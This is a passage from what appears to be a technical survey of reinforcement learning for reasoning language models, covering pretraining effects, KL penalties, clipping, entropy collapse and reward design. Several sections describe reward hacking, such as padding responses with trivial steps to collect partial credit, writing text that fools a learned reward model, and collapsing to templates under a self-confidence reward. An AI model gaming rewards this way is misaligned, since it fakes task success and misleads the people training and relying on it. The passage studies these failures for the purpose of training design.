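Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied problem-solving skills, rather than the format of solutions, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic problems. A program lays out the calculations and then turns them into a story about, say, a zoo or a school, so the researchers know how many operations each problem needs and can check every step. They counted a response as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which rules out lucky answers.

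The pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations. The team then ran GRPO on problems from one of four ranges of difficulty and tested the models on three:

| Operations in the test problem | Base model, 128 attempts | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Solves nearly all | pass@1 rises, but pass@128 does not |
| 11 to 14 | Solves some | pass@128 rises after training on 11 to 14 operations |
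| 15 to 20 | Solves almost none | pass@128 rises after training on 11 to 14 operations |

The first row shows no improvement partly because the base model had almost no failures left to fix. In the last row, rewards on shorter problems made longer ones solvable, which is evidence against the third premise of the sampling argument.

The best training problems were at what Zhang and colleagues call the edge of competence, where the model usually fails on a single attempt but succeeds at least once in many. They argue that this finding reconciles the two sides of the dispute. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts, while Yuan and colleagues invented tasks that pretraining had barely covered.

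In another experiment, the models were pretrained on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only on the simplest, two-operation problems in a second. The team varied how much of the pretraining data came from the second setting, then ran GRPO on problems of all lengths from both. When that share was 0.1% or less, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to the second setting. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there.

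The arithmetic was the same in both settings, so the model mainly had to become familiar with a new kind of story. Even 0.1% of a 10-billion-token collection, or about 10 million tokens, was not enough. The threshold probably doesn't apply directly to larger models, because a model trained on a large part of the internet has already learned how people talk about schools and zoos.

Developers can also fill such gaps after pretraining through mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a narrower set of texts chosen to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and GRPO in several ways, using problems of 11 to 14 operations for both. Spending most of the compute on mid-training and a little on GRPO gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length. For problems of 15 to 20 operations, spending most of it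 on GRPO worked better, though some mid-training still helped.

Mid-training may explain why Qwen models respond to reinforcement learning so much better than Llama models. According to Zhang and colleagues, *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning text did about as well after reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen base models. If so, much of the difference between the two families comes from the data they were trained on before reinforcement learning.

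### Reinforcement learning straight from a base model

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions also changes the starting model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether this fine-tuning causes the sharpening that others had attributed to reinforcement learning. They pretrained a billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They trained each copy in three separate ways: with GRPO alone, with fine-tuning alone, and with fine-tuning followed by GRPO. The fine-tuning data contained one worked solution per problem.

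Applied after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, GRPO alone did about as well as fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

GRPO raised pass@32 when training started from the base model. When fine-tuning came first, it raised pass@32 considerably, and GRPO then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening is largely a result of the earlier fine-tuning. In their view, a fine-tuned model has already seen solutions to the training problems, so GRPO mostly refines them, while a base model has to discover its own.

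But the two routes ended with about the same pass@32, so the labels partly reflect where each GRPO run started. Suppose a base model has a pass@32 of 40% and fine-tuning raises it to 72%. If GRPO then brings both models to 70%, it has expanded what the base model can solve by 30 points and narrowed what the fine-tuned model can solve by 2 points, even though both end with the same score.

The conclusion also conflicts with experiments by Yue and colleagues, who ran GRPO directly on a Qwen base model and found that pass@256 fell as training continued. That model had no separate fine-tuning stage, though its pretraining text may have included many worked solutions. They also drew many more than 32 samples per problem, and 32 may be too few to reveal solutions that training makes rare.

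Results from the earliest copies need particular caution. Bansal, Mohri, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and Kakade trained these copies with four random seeds and reported the best, according to an earlier version of the work, *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026). At 4 billion tokens, a run with an unfavourable seed reached almost the same training reward as one with a favourable seed, but its pass@1 on test problems barely improved and its pass@32 fell. This instability disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

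GRPO alone was less successful on the harder MATH problems, where it improved on the base model but never caught up with fine-tuning followed by GRPO. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters and the same pretraining text, scored higher both before and after GRPO, but its gain from GRPO was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain much larger. Some of that text consisted of solutions to MATH-style problems, so the experiment shows the value of closely related data more than of mathematical text in general.

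Sampling more responses did not make up for a weak starting model. On both easy and hard selections of GSM8K-style problems, runs with 5 and 64 responses per prompt reached similar final scores. More varied solutions in the fine-tuning data helped. When that data included all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, fine-tuning alone beat GRPO on pass@32.

### The whole pipeline in chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to measure how pretraining and reinforcement learning combine. They pretrained models at ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next move using a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They removed every game that contained a position used in the later puzzles.

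The team then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on reasoning traces written entirely in chess moves. Each trace listed several possible continuations of a puzzle, which the team had sampled from a pretrained model. The model learned to write such a list and then choose the best continuation. Finally, the team trained it with GRPO on puzzles with one correct line of play. The model received a reward of 1 if it found every move in the line and 0 otherwise.

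The main sweep of reinforcement learning covered four sizes between 20 million and 680 million parameters, with 36 combinations of size and pretraining length. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the following law described pass@1 well:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C$ the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The reference amount $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. $f$ is the model's score at $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and it rises as the pretraining loss falls. The slope $g$ is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. If $f$ were 30% and $g$ were 5 points, for example, the model would score 25% with a tenth of the reference compute and 20% with a hundredth.

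A model with lower pretraining loss scores higher at the same reinforcement learning compute, and a model pretrained on more tokens improves faster as that compute increases. The effect of more tokens is modest, since in the fits ten times as many tokens added about 2 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

The link between pretraining loss and final score became stronger as reinforcement learning continued. Their rank correlation rose from 0.93 at $10^{16}$ operations of reinforcement learning to 0.99 at $10^{20}$. If reinforcement learning could make up for weak pretraining, the link should have weakened. The scores come from lines fitted to each run, so some are extrapolations.

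Given only model size and token count, the law also predicted the results of runs that the team had left out of the fit, with a typical error of about 2 points. When they left out every run of the largest model, the error grew to nearly 5 points. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to show where their scores would level off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with a lower pretraining loss.

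For a given training recipe, the starting model seems to set a limit on pass@1. Yue and colleagues proposed a different limit, which concerns the problems a starting model can solve in many attempts. To test it, Shen and colleagues also measured pass@16. Reinforcement learning raised pass@16 for the smallest model, but for larger ones it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Using that compute for more pretraining instead often raised pass@16 more. All the reinforcement learning runs began after supervised fine-tuning, so they fit the pattern that Bansal and colleagues found. Sixteen attempts are too few to show whether reinforcement learning made very rare solutions more common.

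The best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning depended on the total budget. With a small budget, pass@1 was highest when nearly all of it went to pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

The team repeated part of the study with a billion-parameter language model trained mainly on mathematical text, using 14 copies pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Again, copies with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after reinforcement learning, and those pretrained for longer tended to improve faster. The exact numbers from chess probably don't carry over, because chess has a tiny vocabulary and requires no knowledge of the world.

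### Which moves became more likely

A chess position has a short list of legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability of every move before and after reinforcement learning. They did this for one model with 50 million parameters, averaging over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle.

They first tested whether training had only sharpened the model's preferences by raising every move's probability to the same power, as power sampling does for whole responses. After 750 steps, the best single exponent was 1.35, so the model had become more decisive on average. But this exponent accounted for only 17% of the difference between the old and new move probabilities. The best exponent also varied between positions, with the middle half of values between 1.14 and 2.81.

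The result rules out uniform sharpening of the probabilities of moves, but not of complete responses. The model writes a reasoning trace before it moves, and many traces can lead to the same move. Sharpening the probabilities of complete responses could therefore make some moves more likely and others less likely in ways that no single exponent on the move probabilities would match.

Shen and colleagues then sorted positions by what happened to the correct move during training. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's three most likely moves, and training made it more likely. On harder puzzles, training more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, which they call tail discovery. But it also more often reinforced a wrong move that was already likely, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

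One of the hardest puzzles shows both changes. The pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, but the correct move's probability stayed low. During reinforcement learning, the correct move became the most likely, although a wrong move kept a substantial share.

A move with a probability just under 5% is not very rare. A model that plays a move 5% of the time has a 56% chance of playing it at least once in 16 attempts, so many tail discoveries would count as sharpening even with a small sampling budget. Tail discoveries matter more when a puzzle needs several such moves, since a model would find three of them in a row only about once in 8,000 attempts.

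The test puzzles were different from the training puzzles, so the model never earned a reward for the correct moves that became more likely. It must have learned something in training that also applied to the test puzzles. The same transfer may explain why some wrong moves also became more likely, since a habit that wins many puzzles can be a mistake in others. Together, these gains and losses help explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 barely changed.

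After training, the models considered more alternatives in their reasoning traces and proposed better moves, but they did not look further ahead. They remained poor at finding long sequences of correct moves.

### Why AlphaZero could start from nothing

Game-playing programs give the strongest reason to doubt that pretraining must limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. AlphaGo began by imitating human games. Its successor AlphaZero skipped that step and, as Shen and colleagues note, learned stronger strategies entirely by playing against itself.

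Self-play lets a program learn even if it starts by choosing moves at random. A game of Go between two random players still ends with a winner, and each side wins about half the time, so the rewards vary as much as they can. The opponent improves along with the program, which keeps the games at a suitable level without anyone designing a curriculum. By contrast, a language model that writes random tokens will fail a mathematics problem every time, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

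Chess and Go also offer far fewer choices at each step than language does. A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves and a Go board has 361 points, while a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands. Picking legal moves at random always produces a legal game, but picking tokens at random almost never produces a readable sentence.

AlphaZero also searches before it moves. It explores many continuations, estimates which side each one favours, and trains its network to prefer the moves the search found best, so the network learns from better choices than it would have made without search. This weakens the first premise of the sampling argument, because the training target no longer comes only from what the network already tends to do. Searching through text is harder because nobody has a way to list the useful next steps in a proof, or to judge an unfinished one, that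 is as reliable as using the rules of chess to list every possible next position.

For these reasons, Shen and colleagues think it is currently impractical for language models to learn from experience alone. The subject is only part of the obstacle, because their chess models also gained little from reinforcement learning after weak pretraining, even though AlphaZero learned chess without human games. Unlike AlphaZero, their models trained on fixed puzzles with one accepted solution, had no opponent of their own strength and used no separate search. This setup is much closer to how developers train language models on mathematics.

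## How constraints on training hold a model in place or push it away

The rules of chess exclude most moves before AlphaZero starts to learn. Developers who train language models also set constraints on which responses or policies training allows. These differ from rewards, which favour responses that achieve something.

Some constraints, such as a KL penalty and clipping, hold a model near its starting point. Others work against its usual behavior. An entropy floor requires some variety in its outputs, a length budget caps the number of tokens, and a ban makes a particular strategy unavailable or worthless.

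A penalty acts as a soft limit. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes how the first project to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models chose a target KL divergence, then strengthened the penalty whenever the model drifted past the target and weakened it when the model stayed closer. Each adjustment changed the penalty's strength by at most 2%.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

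With a penalty of strength $\beta$, training maximizes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model, usually the starting model. Both terms are averages over the trained model's responses, so they combine into one sum:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\, \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominators add up to some number $Z$. Dividing each of them by $Z$ gives a probability distribution,

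$$\pi^\star(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^\star).$$

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^\star$ and negative otherwise. So the best policy is $\pi^\star$, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalizes.

If correct responses earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, this multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. The effect depends enormously on $\beta$:

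| Penalty strength β | Odds of success multiplied by | From one in a thousand | From one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 96% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | almost 100% | 99.8% |

The middle row is easier to understand by comparing the reward with the penalty for moving the policy. Making a success of probability $P$ certain moves the policy by $\ln(1/P)$ nats, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.1 per nat. For a one-in-a-thousand success the penalty is 0.69, which is less than the reward of 1. For a one-in-a-million success it is 1.38, which is more than the reward, so the full change isn't worth making.

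A weak penalty therefore doesn't by itself explain why a model would keep to what it already does. At $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, even an extremely rare success would become nearly certain at the optimum. But the formula describes where perfect training would end, not how long it would take. A model that never samples a success gets no closer to this optimum, however weak the penalty.

The formula also assumes that training can produce any distribution, but real updates change wording along with substance. The change of style in the earlier example added 10 nats to a response, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty for that equals the reward for a correct answer. A moderately strong penalty could therefore hold back a model whose new method comes with a new way of writing.

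### Equal rewards keep the old preferences

Under the optimal policy, the relative odds of two responses are

$$\frac{\pi^\star(y_1)}{\pi^\star(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

If both responses earn the same reward, the second factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. If the reference model gives one correct answer 100 times as often as another, the first remains 100 times as likely, whatever the value of $\beta$.

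GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from this that when a model loses variety, the cause is often the objective itself rather than a failure to optimize it. A small difference in reward makes the preference for one response over another far more extreme. When $\beta = 0.001$ and two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the one that earns 0.1 more reward becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

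The result matters for rare strategies too. Take the earlier example of a familiar strategy that succeeds 60% of the time and a perfect one that the model uses with probability 0.0001. With a weak penalty, the optimum keeps the correct responses in their old proportions and drops the failures, so the perfect strategy's share rises only to 0.00017. (A real model facing a new problem can't always tell which of its familiar attempts will fail, and this gives the reliable strategy a larger advantage than the formula does.)

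GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The theory predicts only that the two answers keep their original odds. Unless those odds were already extreme, something else in training, perhaps chance differences between samples, must have eliminated the other answer.

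Their remedy adjusts the reward to cancel out the old preference. At $\beta = 0.1$, a correct response that is 100 times rarer than the most familiar correct one earns an extra 0.46. In many runs with this adjustment, the model produced 1 and 2 about equally often. However, the bonus has no effect until the model samples the rarer answer.

### When the penalty blocks a correction

A penalty can do harm at the few points where the model needs to change. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) pretrained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers with written working, then used reinforcement learning on numbers one or two digits longer. The model's mistakes clustered at a few "critical tokens", where it tended to treat the number as if it had the old length. Whenever it got one of these tokens wrong, the final answer was wrong.

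They weakened the penalty wherever the pretrained model was unsure. Their measure of certainty is

$$c = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the pretrained model's next-token prediction and $H_{\max}$ the largest value it could have. They multiplied the penalty at each token by a power of $c$. If the model hesitates equally between two characters out of 16, for example, $c$ is 0.75, and raising it to the tenth power leaves about 6% of the penalty. At a token where $c$ is 0.999, 99% remains.

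After pretraining on additions of up to seven digits, models trained with this version clearly outperformed those trained with the standard penalty on eight-digit additions. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to its starting value. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is very simple and that the method doesn't deal with overconfidence. A model that is confidently wrong still faces nearly the full penalty, and strong habits are likely to involve this kind of overconfidence.

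### Training without the penalty

Many developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long reasoning can move far from its starting distribution anyway. According to Lambert, the recent GLM-5 and Kimi K3 recipes also have no penalty for moving away from a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for models that operate a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out.

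Removing the penalty does not send the model far from where it started, as Shenfeld and colleagues showed with penalty-free GRPO runs. *RLVR Reward Landscape*, a draft case study, followed a half-billion-parameter model through another GRPO run without a penalty and, at each saved stage, made 441 variants by moving the weights along two random directions. By step 10, variants whose outputs differed more from the current model's tended to earn less reward. However, random changes usually damage a trained model, so this result doesn't rule out that some direction would improve it.

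The penalty also does not seem to be the main thing that protects old skills. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on Llama and Qwen models with a penalty of 0.05 and with none. The balance between new skills gained and old ones lost was similar in both cases, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Most of the protection came from training on the model's own samples. A penalty designed to preserve existing abilities can still help. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot much more mathematics without one.

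A penalty for moving away from the starting model can also preserve variety, because that model's responses are usually more varied than the trained model's. *ReToolSQL* (2026) compared two runs that taught a small Gemma model to write database queries. One had no penalty, and the other had a penalty that started at $\beta = 0.005$ and fell to zero by step 80. Without the penalty, entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. The model trained with the early penalty kept learning past step 100 and finished about 2 points higher.

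The case for a penalty is strongest when a model can game its reward. *Two is better than one* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model without an answer key, rewarding it for confidence and for agreement among its own answers. Without a selective KL penalty, its responses shrank to short templates around step 240 and its math accuracy fell to 1% or 2%. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), an image generator rewarded for legible text ended up producing plain text on flat backgrounds in a run that drifted quickly.

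Under the formula for the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, a nonsensical response that the starting model would give once in a billion attempts stays very rare even if it earns full reward. But the formula raises the probability of a fluent trick by the same factor as that of an honest solution with the same reward. If the starting model would try the trick once in a thousand attempts, and honest solutions are no more common, the penalty won't stop the trick from spreading. RLVR needs less protection from the penalty when its checks are hard to fool, which is one reason developers can often omit it.

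### Clipping slows a change but doesn't forbid it

Clipping compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the sample. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two and $A$ the advantage, the objective for that token is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big).$$

With the usual limit of 0.2, there is no further gain from raising the token's probability by more than 20% when the advantage is positive, or from lowering it by more than 20% when the advantage is negative.

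Clipping limits each update relative to the model that produced the latest samples, so the limit shifts as the model changes. A token that starts with probability 0.01 and rises by 20% a round passes 0.5 after 22 rounds, provided the model samples it and earns reward for it each time. Clipping slows the growth of rare choices, but it can't by itself explain why a model would stay confined to what pretraining made likely over thousands of rounds.

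*DAPO* found that the tokens affected by the upper limit were mostly unlikely, with an average probability below 0.2. It raised the limit to 0.28, which would cut the 22 rounds to 16, and entropy stayed higher during training. On the 2024 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 30% with plain GRPO and 50% with all of *DAPO*'s changes. Adding the looser limit contributed 2 of those 20 points, and replacing groups in which the responses were all right or all wrong contributed 8.

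They left the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) supports that choice. It proves that, with random rewards and under certain conditions, the lower limit raises entropy while the upper one reduces it. It also reports the same pattern in ordinary training on mathematics, where adjusting the two limits prevented entropy from collapsing and improved pass@k. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues found that entropy under random rewards fell steadily with clipping and could rise without it, but some of their models broke down completely when nothing limited the size of an update.

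### Why entropy falls as reward rises

Clipping is only part of the reason that a model's choices narrow. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the effect of a small update on the entropy $H$ of the next token. If the update changes the score of token $a$ by $\Delta z_a$, then

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\ln \pi(a),\, \Delta z_a\big).$$

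Entropy falls when training raises the scores of tokens that are already likely. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.325. Raising the likely token's score by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.02, and raising the unlikely token's score by 0.1 increases it by about as much. In practice the likely tokens are usually the ones that earn reward, so the covariance stays mostly positive.

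The decline is fast. According to a 2025 blog summary of *The Entropy Mechanism*, the team trained eleven models from four families without a KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. The team fitted the link between entropy and score $R$ with

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

With $a = 30$ and $b = 80$, for example, the score would be 25 at an entropy of 0.6, 47 at 0.1 and 50 at zero, so a model at 0.1 would have only about 3 points left to gain. The curve, fitted to the first 36 steps of a run, predicted scores over the next 200 steps to within about one point.

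Cui and colleagues infer that a model trades entropy for performance and stops improving when it runs out. To slow the loss, they target the small fraction of tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov ignores some of these tokens in the update. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them, measured from the recent policy and not from the starting model. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) used KL-Cov on just 0.02% of tokens. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page for the software the team used, the average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks are:

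| Method | 7B model | 32B model | 32B model, 2024 AIME only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| Looser upper clip | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

These results also show that the ceiling predicted by the fitted curve depends on the training recipe as well as the model. On a single curve, higher entropy always goes with a lower score. KL-Cov ended with more than ten times GRPO's entropy and a higher score, so the two recipes must follow different curves.

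Preserving entropy doesn't reliably improve a model either. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and ranking them by accuracy gave a different order than ranking them by entropy. In one 7B run, entropy fell almost to zero early on, yet the model still solved 71% of MATH500. In another, with Clip-Cov, accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as responses ran into the length limit. Nearly all attempts then failed, which left little reward signal to help the model recover. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run whose entropy stayed "alive but undirected" while its accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

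### Making the present strategy costly

An entropy floor is meant to push a model out of its habits without specifying a better strategy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a version that strengthens an entropy bonus whenever entropy drops below its level before training. A developer could also penalize or forbid a specific habit. These constraints make the current strategy less rewarding, so training should favour something else.

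The argument for it is strongest at a local optimum. In the earlier geometry example, coordinates succeed 60% of the time and constructions only 20% until the model has practised them, so reward alone pushes it towards coordinates. If solutions with coordinates earn nothing, the expected reward becomes

$$J = s\,q,$$

where $q$ is the share of attempts that use constructions and $s$ their success rate. Now using constructions more often and getting better at them both raise the reward. Once $s$ passes 0.6, the developer can lift the ban and the model will have no reason to go back. The developer has to recognize the old habit, but doesn't need to know how to carry out the new strategy.

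The same ban achieves much less on a plateau. Suppose again that the perfect strategy has a probability of 0.0001 and the familiar one succeeds 60% of the time. Withdrawing the reward from the familiar strategy strengthens the push toward the perfect one only from 0.00004 to 0.0001, because the push is still proportional to the perfect strategy's small probability. As in the earlier case where the familiar strategy always fails, GRPO gets no signal from 624 out of 625 groups of 16, so those groups don't move the model away from the familiar strategy either.

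A developer could instead block the habit during sampling. If the habit takes up 99% of the model's attempts, blocking it makes every other strategy 100 times as likely. A strategy with a 1 in 10,000 chance rises to 1 in 100 and appears in about 15% of groups, often enough to learn from, but one with a 1 in a billion chance rises only to 1 in 10 million. Blocking also makes useless strategies 100 times as likely, so the better strategy gains nothing relative to them.

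This kind of block would suit Zhou and Li's Countdown model, which could often finish a puzzle from an opening it had stopped using. A program can easily recognize an opening such as "4 ×" and exclude it. A general way of reasoning is much harder to recognize, and the model may satisfy the rule with a trivial variation, such as meeting an entropy floor by rewording the same solution. In ProRL, token choices stayed varied while the final answers became more uniform.

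A constraint can also penalize good responses. *DAPO* at first gave a failing reward to any response that exceeded the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound. Leaving those responses out of the update raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%, three times the gain from loosening the upper clip. *DAPO* then replaced the sudden penalty with a gradual one. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing, and the deduction grows to half a point of reward at 18,432 tokens and a full point at 20,480.

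## How the design of the reward changes what is found

Developers can also change what earns reward. With the usual pass-or-fail reward, a group in which every response fails contributes nothing to GRPO's update, and such groups are common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four responses from one training run. Every response was wrong in 55% of the groups and right in another 14.5%. Together these made up 69.5% of the groups, compared with the 32% expected if the model had solved each problem 25% of the time. In an early measurement, the model had no successes on 57.5% of the problems and no failures on 22.5%.

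The paper's remedy raised pass@1 by 11.9 points but pass@100 by only 2.2, so a stronger training signal does not necessarily lead a model to new solutions. Other designs give credit for partial success, reward a set of responses together, add a bonus for variety, or penalize failures.

### Partial credit and process rewards

Rewarding intermediate results lets a model learn from partial solutions, which are more common than complete ones. Suppose a problem has five stages, and a model that has completed the earlier stages gets the next one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, so a group of 16 attempts almost never contains a success. But 81% of groups contain at least one attempt that completes the first stage. Once training has made that stage reliable, the model completes the second in about 10% of its attempts, and training can then make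 each later stage reliable in the same way.

Pan and colleagues write the objective for such step-level rewards as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(x, y_{\le \tau_k})\right],$$

where $\tau_k$ is the position of the last token in step $k$. When every response fails, GRPO still gets a signal if some responses got further than others. If they all fail at the first stage, their rewards are equal and the signal disappears again.

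The theorem on process rewards assumed a checker that never makes mistakes. In programming, developers have a cheap substitute, the share of tests that a program passes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared this reward with one that pays only for passing every test. They trained three models on 3,521 problems for 768 updates, with 16 responses per problem, and tested them on 403 others. One model also trained with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation:

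| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all tests / share of tests | pass@16, all tests / share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% / 40.9% | 57.6% / 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% / 40.8% | 58.8% / 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% / 44.2% | 59.1% / 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% / 22.8% | 30.5% / 28.8% |

In the first of these comparisons, partial credit sped up early learning, but the lead disappeared. By the end, pass@16 was about 2 points lower with partial credit in all four comparisons. The two GRPO versions of the DeepSeek model also solved nearly the same training problems. Only 97 problems were solved by one version but not the other, and each version solved about half of those.

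Partial credit did supply more feedback. Among groups whose rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained at least three different scores. To test whether this feedback led toward correct programs, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which a whole group had failed and obtained a correct program for each from DeepSeek-R1. They then made one small update from the failed group and measured the change in the correct program's likelihood, which was close to zero. The change was clearly larger when they added a reworded correct solution to the group.

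The failed responses pushed the model in conflicting directions. In one problem, each entry of the output matrix must be the product of all the other entries of a given matrix. A brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while a program with a better method failed because of a bug. Partial credit reinforced the first and discouraged the second. DeepSeek-R1, used as a judge, found such conflicts in 57% of the 392 groups. The measurement tracked only one correct program per problem, so it may have missed updates that made other correct programs more likely, but the final scores show little sign of this.

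These results differ from those of Sun and colleagues, whose model mastered the HAS puzzles only after a warm-up with partial credit. When Li and colleagues gave partial credit for the first 256 updates, the final scores were almost the same as without it. This is probably because their model already produced plenty of correct programs for the strict reward to reinforce, while Sun and colleagues' model had almost no successes on HAS before the warm-up.

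### Collecting partial credit without solving the problem

A model can learn to collect intermediate rewards instead of solving the problem. If each correct step earns 0.1 and a correct final answer earns 1, a correct five-step solution earns 1.5. A response with 20 trivially correct steps and no answer earns 2, so training will favour padding.

One way to prevent this is to pay for progress instead of for steps. Let $\Phi_k$ be the estimated chance of success after step $k$, and let the reward for that step be $\Phi_k - \Phi_{k-1}$. The rewards for a whole response then add up to

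$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\Phi_k - \Phi_{k-1}) = \Phi_K - \Phi_0.$$

Steps that leave the estimate unchanged now earn nothing. But the model can still gain reward by writing text that raises the estimate without improving the solution, and this becomes easier as training goes on. Pan and colleagues point out that a learned reward model is trained on only a limited set of responses. As the policy trains, its responses move away from that set, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. Even small changes in wording can alter its scores considerably.

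### Rewarding a set of responses for one success

In pass@k training, a set of $k$ responses earns the reward if at least one of them is correct. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) argues that this matches how people use models, since they often request several responses and pick one. If the success rate on a problem is $s$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-s)^k$, and differentiating it gives

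$$\nabla\big[1-(1-s)^k\big] = k(1-s)^{k-1}\,\nabla s.$$

The gradient of the ordinary objective is $\nabla s$, where $s$ is the model's success rate on a problem. Pass@k training multiplies this gradient by $k(1-s)^{k-1}$. At $k=16$, this weight is about 14 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.0005 for one it solves half the time, because 16 attempts at the second problem almost certainly include a success already. *RSPO* (2025) notes that pass@k training strengthens the gradient only where the weight is greater than 1, which at $k=16$ means success rates below about 17%.

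A related objective maximizes the logarithm of the success rate. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, show that its gradient is a weighted sum of all the pass@k gradients:

$$\nabla \ln s = \frac{\nabla s}{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

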